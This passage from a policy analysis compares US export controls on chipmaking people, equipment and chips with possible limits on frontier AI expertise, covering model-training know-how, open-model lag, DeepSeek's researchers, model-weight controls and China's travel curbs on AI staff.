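| Reversibility | Easy in law, though people may not return | Moderate, licence by licence | Hard once customers switch | Easy |

American engineers left Chinese fabs within days, but experiments on an advanced line take months, so even a serious loss of skill would take time to become visible. Equipment controls take even longer to have an effect, and China bought most of its immersion scanners after the first controls began. A ban on chips stops new computing power as soon as the last shipment arrives, although the chips China already has keep working for years.

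Chinese firms can get around controls on people by replacing Americans with engineers of other nationalities, whom the rule doesn't cover, and some Americans, such as AMEC's Gerald Yin, can change nationality. Firms can get around controls on servicing by using local staff and copied parts. Whole scanners are rarely diverted, though the Shenzhen EUV project bought second-hand components through intermediaries. Smaller tools are easier to hide and easier for Chinese makers to replace.

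Unlike the other controls, the US-person rule needed no other government's agreement, and Washington could write it in a week. But it could not cover the Taiwanese, Korean and Dutch engineers who mattered at SMIC, CXMT and the EUV project, and their governments would have to agree to any wider version. Taiwan and South Korea have so far relied mainly on trade-secret law, which punishes people for what they take but leaves them free to use their experience. Controls on servicing and equipment depend on cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan. Chip controls depend most on governments such as those of Singapore and Malaysia, where data centres and resellers handle American chips.

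The US-person rule costs American companies little beyond what the equipment controls already cost them. It affects a few hundred engineers and may make America less attractive to foreign ones. The equipment controls cost companies much more. Applied, Lam and KLA earned a combined $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, and toolmakers use such income to fund the research that keeps them ahead.

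ChinaTalk estimates that servicing in China brings in up to a quarter of an allied toolmaker's revenue. That figure probably includes machine sales, since ASML expects all its business in China to make up only about 20% of its sales in 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced processors to China in the three months to October, and has told investors to expect no more such sales.

The controls also hurt other companies. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines. CSIS warns that cutting off CXMT and YMTC would worsen a shortage of memory. China can also retaliate. After the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, partly under American pressure, Chinese countermeasures disrupted supplies so badly that Honda stopped production at plants in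 Mexico.

BIS needs few inspectors to enforce the US-person rule on Americans with ties at home. Toolmakers also comply, as their withdrawal in 2022 showed. Servicing controls are harder to enforce if toolmakers' former employees keep servicing machines on their own, and chip controls are the hardest because there are millions of chips. BIS is also short of staff. CSIS describes "massive staff departures", including officials who had negotiated earlier agreements with allies. These losses would make every control on the list harder to run, especially a servicing scheme that needs an expert decision on each application.

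Chip controls have proved the easiest to undo. Washington reversed its restriction on Nvidia's H20 within months and later allowed the more powerful H200 case by case. The AI Overwatch Act, the other chip bill in the defence package, would make such reversals harder by blocking chips of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell class for at least 18 months. BIS can loosen equipment rules just as quickly, but a fab that has spent two years adapting its process to Chinese etchers may not switch back. The MATCH Act would also take that decision away from BIS until the law expired, unless Congress changed it first.

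The US-person rule is easy to relax too, as BIS showed when it exempted toolmakers' staff. But relaxing it could not make a Chinese company rely on Americans again once it had learned to manage without them, or restore the citizenship of an engineer who had given it up to keep his job.

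## Limiting the spread of frontier AI expertise

The United States restricts chips and chipmaking mainly to slow Chinese AI. AI laboratories, like chipmakers, depend on a small number of experienced people, but no American rule covers the researchers who train frontier models, the most capable at the time, as the US-person rule covers chip engineers. The chip case is only a partial guide to whether such a rule would work, because experience has a different value in training a model than in running a fab.

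### What people know that papers leave out

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict the next piece of a text. To train one, engineers start with random weights and run predictions on a huge collection of text. After each batch, the program measures the error, called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this about a million times on thousands of chips over two or three months. Engineers then train the model further on good answers and on tasks whose results a program can check.

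Much of this know-how is codified. Papers describe how to arrange the calculations and how much text to use for a model of a given size. The basic software is free, and anyone can download the weights of many strong models. Laboratories' secrets are often codified too. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out details of the model's size, training data and hardware that would fit on a page. A researcher who changes employers can carry such facts in her head.

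Keeping a large training run going is more like the work of a fab's process engineers. Suppose the loss falls steadily for three weeks and then jumps. The cause may be a bad stretch of data, steps that are too large, or one chip among thousands that miscalculates without reporting an error. The engineers can return to the last saved copy of the weights and restart with smaller steps, but if a chip is at fault, the loss will jump again a few days later. On 10,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each, every lost day costs $480,000.

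Software has taken over part of this work. When Meta trained OPT, a language model it released in 2022, on about 1,000 chips, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips. That run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, but Meta reported that only three of these stops needed much manual work.

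Choosing which experiments to scale up seems harder to automate. Laboratories test ideas in small runs because they can afford few large ones. Suppose the errors of two methods fall with computing power, C, as follows:

A: 1.00 × C^(−0.05)

B: 1.10 × C^(−0.07)

In a small test, where C is 1, B's error is 10% higher than A's. With ten times the computing power it is 5% higher, and with 10,000 times it is more than 8% lower. A researcher who has seen only the two smaller tests must guess whether the trend will hold for another thousandfold increase. The formula is published, but results are noisy and some trends don't continue. Someone who has watched many methods succeed or fail at scale probably guesses better.

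| | Advanced fab | Frontier AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Codified | Recipes, drawings, tool settings | Papers, code, configuration files, weights |
| Tacit | Matching chambers, tracing defects, choosing what to test | Rescuing large runs, choosing what to scale up |
| Time to get a result | About three months through the whole line | Hours or days for a small run, two or three months for a full one |
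| Repeating a success | Each new chip can fail | Copying the weights costs almost nothing |
| Supplier's staff | On site throughout | Mostly remote, through a cloud company |

An AI laboratory whose tests take two days can run about 180 rounds a year, while a fab can run four. A less experienced team can therefore learn faster in AI than in chip fabrication, if it has the chips to run the tests.

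A trained model can be copied, so a laboratory needs only one successful training run, whereas a fab with a 30% yield loses 70% of its chips for as long as the problem lasts. If each attempt at a large model has a 30% chance of working, a laboratory that tries five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of at least one success. Experience mostly reduces the number of failed runs, so a laboratory with plenty of computing power can manage with less of it. Chip controls have left Chinese laboratories short of computing power, which should make experienced people more valuable to them.

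Suppliers' staff matter less to AI laboratories than to fabs, because thousands of engineers already know the software that comes with Nvidia's chips. But a laboratory that has to switch to unfamiliar hardware needs the supplier's engineers, as a fab does. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend processors. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful run and went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

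### The lag of open models

No one measures the spread of this expertise directly, but researchers measure how long followers take to match the leaders. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Chinese laboratories made the strongest of these open models.

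Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60, below the 153.45 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November, so Kimi was at least five months behind at release by the stricter test.

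Other measurements give longer lags. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot practise on, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch accepts that its method may understate the gap, partly for this reason and partly because closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

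A lag of four to eight months is short compared with the lag in chips, where SMIC's N+3 came about five years after the TSMC process it roughly matches in density.

The lag depends on money and chips as well as on what researchers know. It also depends on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, without anyone having to change jobs. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) would cost $100,000 at $10 per million tokens. Each government has accused the other side of stealing its models' capabilities, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). In September, China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to the American model Claude, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

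### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Outsiders have studied the staff of DeepSeek more closely than those of any other Chinese AI laboratory. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of the 223 researchers credited on its first five main papers. Their 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, adds two papers and covers 356 researchers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had held an American affiliation, and the remaining 46 had foreign experience only outside the United States.

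Johnston and Zegart conclude that China now produces frontier researchers on a large scale without American help. The numbers support that, but they don't show China becoming more independent. The share of researchers with wholly Chinese careers was slightly higher a year earlier, at 55.2%. According to the Hoover Institution, 49 of the 201 researchers in the 2025 study (24%) had held an American research position. That share rose to 30% in the update, though the update's stricter rule for including authors may account for some of the rise.

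They also conclude that the United States trains researchers and then loses them. Among DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, and most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States went back to China. The length of their stay did not predict whether they returned. But a sample of DeepSeek authors can't show how many Chinese researchers leave the United States, because it would miss most of those who stayed, even if they were the large majority. Surveys for the US National Science Foundation have long found that most Chinese citizens with American science doctorates are still in the United States five years later.

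Johnston and Zegart found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that 63% of DeepSeek researchers with American affiliations had spent just one year in the United States. A year is long enough to learn how a good research group chooses its experiments, and Collins's laser builders needed less time. However, few university groups train models anywhere near the frontier. The researchers with American affiliations are also the most cited group at DeepSeek, averaging 4,108 citations each. But citations are a poor measure of skill at running large models, and the median for all the DeepSeek researchers studied rose from 249 to 681 in a year partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own 2025 papers.

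An American rule on people could do little about most of these careers. A version of the US-person rule would cover only US persons, and the study doesn't report nationality. Most of the researchers with American experience are now in China, so a rule on foreigners in American laboratories would have had to apply years ago, when many of them were students doing open research.

### American law on AI expertise

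The export regulations already restrict what foreigners may learn inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule doesn't cover green-card holders, so an engineer from Shanghai who becomes a permanent resident moves from the deemed-export rule to the US-person rule on the same day.

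Deemed-export rules cover little of the knowledge used to train AI models. They exclude published research and open-source code, and BIS has exempted deemed exports from its licence requirements for advanced AI chip technology. BIS has never put general model-training methods on its control list, so a laboratory can usually teach them to a Chinese citizen without a licence.

The US-person limits are also narrow. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS said in May 2025 that supplying advanced computing to cloud companies to train models for Chinese-headquartered firms is a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. Masuda Funai's *Beyond the Chip* (2025) interprets this to mean that Americans who sell cloud computing may need a licence if they know what their customers will train. BIS also warned that using Huawei's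 Ascend processors "risks violating" the regulations. An American who joined a Chinese laboratory to give general advice on training would therefore probably need no licence, but could violate the regulations if the laboratory used Ascend chips or worked for the military.

Members of Congress have proposed going further. In 2024 the ENFORCE Act would have let the Commerce Department require licences before Americans helped foreigners build AI systems that threaten national security. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would have barred Americans from advancing AI in China. Neither became law. In August 2026 a bipartisan group including Senators Ron Wyden and John Cornyn asked the administration to ban Americans from supporting foreign civilian intelligence and security agencies, according to The News International's *US lawmakers urge Trump to bar Americans from aiding Chinese security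 agencies* (2026). The Straits Times' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026) reports that the request concerns Chinese and Russian agencies. Such a ban might stop an American from building a surveillance system for China's state security ministry, but it wouldn't stop one from working at DeepSeek.

The other bills mostly concern goods and information. According to The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*, Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced four in August that would, among other things, require annual reports on China's AI capabilities and let BIS hire up to 25 outside specialists. None would restrict Americans' work for Chinese laboratories. In late November, Kasanmascheff (2026) described proposals for the annual defence bill in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Those proposals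 covered chips and licences to export them, and would not restrict such work either.

BIS might act without a new law. Its 2022 argument about China's merging of civilian and military industry would apply to AI models too. BIS also took a broader view of its powers in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. It had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, but WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets the new rule as extending control to that service. Advice is also a service, but it leaves much less trace than a data centre does.

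### The control on model weights

The United States briefly had export controls on model weights, AI's most valuable codified asset. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first such controls, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. They covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but not open models. BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It formally ended the rule on 19 November 2026. BIS replaced the worldwide chip licensing with narrower controls but removed the control on weights without replacing it, along with the provision that extended it to some weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

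A model's weights resemble a finished chip more than a recipe. A thief can run and adapt the model, but doesn't learn how to train a better one. The thief can also distil from it without the limits a paying customer faces. Since a thief would gain only the leading model's advantage over the best open model, stolen weights are worth a lead of several months, and less as time passes.

The threshold would also have been awkward to apply. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵. On those estimates, the control would have covered Grok 4 but missed GPT-5, which scores higher on Epoch's index. Removing the control therefore gave up less than its novelty suggests, though BIS could have lowered the threshold.

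### Non-competes and laboratory security

AI companies have more reason than the government to stop their researchers from taking secrets elsewhere, but their legal means are limited. Most American AI laboratories are in California, where courts do not enforce non-compete clauses. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has reportedly paid some departing staff to stay out of the industry for up to a year. After a year, a method they know may already be in an open model.

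AI engineers often move between companies. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire, which tracks careers through online profiles, found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. About 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. These moves mostly spread expertise among American companies, which export controls don't try to prevent, but they also mean that more people know each company's methods and that those methods can leak from more companies.

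Companies can also turn to trade-secret law. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data-centre software while he was setting up a company in China. Ding had copied files, which leaves a record. It is much harder to prove that someone has used knowledge gained from experience, as in the case of Liang Mong-song at Samsung.

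Laboratory security has the same bias towards things over people. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a laboratory limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold it to one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than 11 days to get it out. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind. These limits do not stop someone from explaining the idea behind a better training method in conversation, which may take only a minute.

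Laboratories can restrict who knows what, and some reportedly do, but researchers then learn less from one another. For example, someone who never hears about another team's failed experiment may repeat it.

### China's limits on its own researchers

China has gone further than the United States in restricting AI researchers themselves. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report, cites unnamed sources who said that leading staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. Beijing had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but it has now extended them to private companies and chosen people for their importance to the country instead of their rank.

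In September 2026 Beijing wrote broader powers into law with new entry and exit rules, which let officials bar people from leaving if they consider them a threat to industrial or technological security. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) lists engineers, founders and specialists among those officials can hold back. Two weeks later, according to InternetUA, Bloomberg reported that spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips.

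Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, seems to have increased Chinese officials' concern, though Bloomberg's sources said the travel limits weren't necessarily connected with it. Beijing ordered the deal undone, and officials reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the investigation.

These limits cover people whom the US-person rule can't, and China can enforce them at the border, but they may backfire. Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers may leave earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that China had done well at bringing talent home but that "it now seems these might be one way journeys". That gives Chinese researchers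 in California a reason not to return. Britain's ban on emigrating artisans similarly discouraged those already abroad from going home.

Travel limits also reduce what Chinese researchers can learn. Most of the links between the laboratories Collins studied were visits and telephone calls, and a laboratory whose best people can't easily attend conferences abroad loses some of that contact. Beijing evidently thinks it would lose more from researchers leaving for good than it would gain from their trips.

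### Whether know-how is the next thing to protect

The argument for limiting the spread of expertise starts with the chip controls. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that computing power should be the main measure of the AI competition between the United States and China, and estimated that the United States would have about 14.3 million AI processors at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It also expects China to look for algorithms that need less computing power and so "render current U.S. controls on semiconductors less relevant". CSIS does not propose controls on researchers, but if China can get around the chip controls with such algorithms, the controls leave a gap by not covering the people who know them.

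Epoch's data give some idea of how much better training methods are worth. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, about six and a half months after Grok 4, and it scored slightly higher (148.22 against 147.43). Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, about one eighty-sixth of its estimate for Grok 4. Better methods may explain much of that difference. The rest could come from distillation, from tuning for public tests, or from error in the Grok 4 estimate, which Epoch labels speculative. Even if better methods explain only a tenth of the difference (a factor of about 1.6 out of 86, on a logarithmic scale), they would be equivalent to a 60% increase in China's stock of training chips.

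Opponents reply that the United States would be limiting its own workforce. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that, among the top fifth working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) recommends that Washington compete harder to attract and keep foreign researchers and improve scientific education at home.

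Suppose a licence requirement for Chinese citizens in American laboratories covered 380 of every 1,000 top researchers and led a tenth of them to leave. If half of those who left joined Chinese laboratories, China would gain 19 people who know American methods first-hand. For comparison, the core group that appears on all seven of DeepSeek's main papers has 31 members. These departure rates are invented, but there is a precedent. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. It kept him in the country for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the development of its missiles.

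The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, investigated academics for undisclosed Chinese ties. Researchers who tracked scientists through their publications found that more Chinese-born scientists left the United States after it began. The pandemic and rising Chinese salaries also led people to return home, so it is unclear how many left because of the programme.

Supporters and critics of limits on AI expertise can both be right, because they often have different rules in mind. A ban on Americans working for Chinese laboratories would cost American companies almost nothing but would probably achieve little, since those laboratories can recruit returning Chinese citizens and graduates at home. A licence rule for foreigners in American laboratories would cover far more knowledge, but it would restrict people who are building American models. The US-person rule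 in chips cost little because it restricted people who worked for Chinese companies, whereas any AI rule with real force would restrict American laboratories' own staff.

They also disagree about the value of a few months. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI leads can't last because capabilities spread as software does, and notes that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He uses this to oppose cutting safety rules for the sake of speed, but it also counts against controls meant to secure a lasting lead. A small gap in benchmark scores can hide a longer lag in time, as Epoch's and CAISI's estimates suggest. Someone who expects AI to improve its own research quickly will still think a six-month lead is worth protecting.

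### When models hold the expertise

AI laboratories now use models for part of their own research, so some skills that once left a laboratory only with its staff may now leave through its products. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini models write and test programs, had sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. An engineer might have found the same improvement after weeks of work and would have taken the skill to their next employer, but a model can repeat the search for anyone who has access to it.

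How much expertise passes into models depends on what laboratories train them on. Training on public papers alone gives a model what any diligent graduate student could learn. If the training data also includes a laboratory's internal logs, failed experiments and debugging sessions, the model may pick up some of the judgement that its researchers never wrote down. Laboratories have good reason to keep such models for their own use, but competition pushes companies to sell their best coding and research assistants, and customers can distil these into models of their own.

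If models become good enough to rescue failing runs, controls on people would miss a growing part of the know-how, and controls on weights and on access to models would matter more. The US government removed its only control on weights just as models were beginning to gain this ability. A laboratory that no expert visits can still learn some of the know-how from a strong model it downloads, an option that the steel plants the Soviet experts never reached did not have.

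Judgement about which experiments to scale up may be the last part of frontier expertise that models learn, because each lesson requires an expensive run and laboratories publish few of their failures. Followers would still need chips to use what they learned from the models.

If AI products were already spreading research skill widely, open models should be catching up with the leading ones faster. Epoch's estimate of their lag instead rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. This is only a rough test, because tighter chip supplies could have lengthened the lag even as better models shortened it, and the leading laboratories may be getting more help from models they haven't released.
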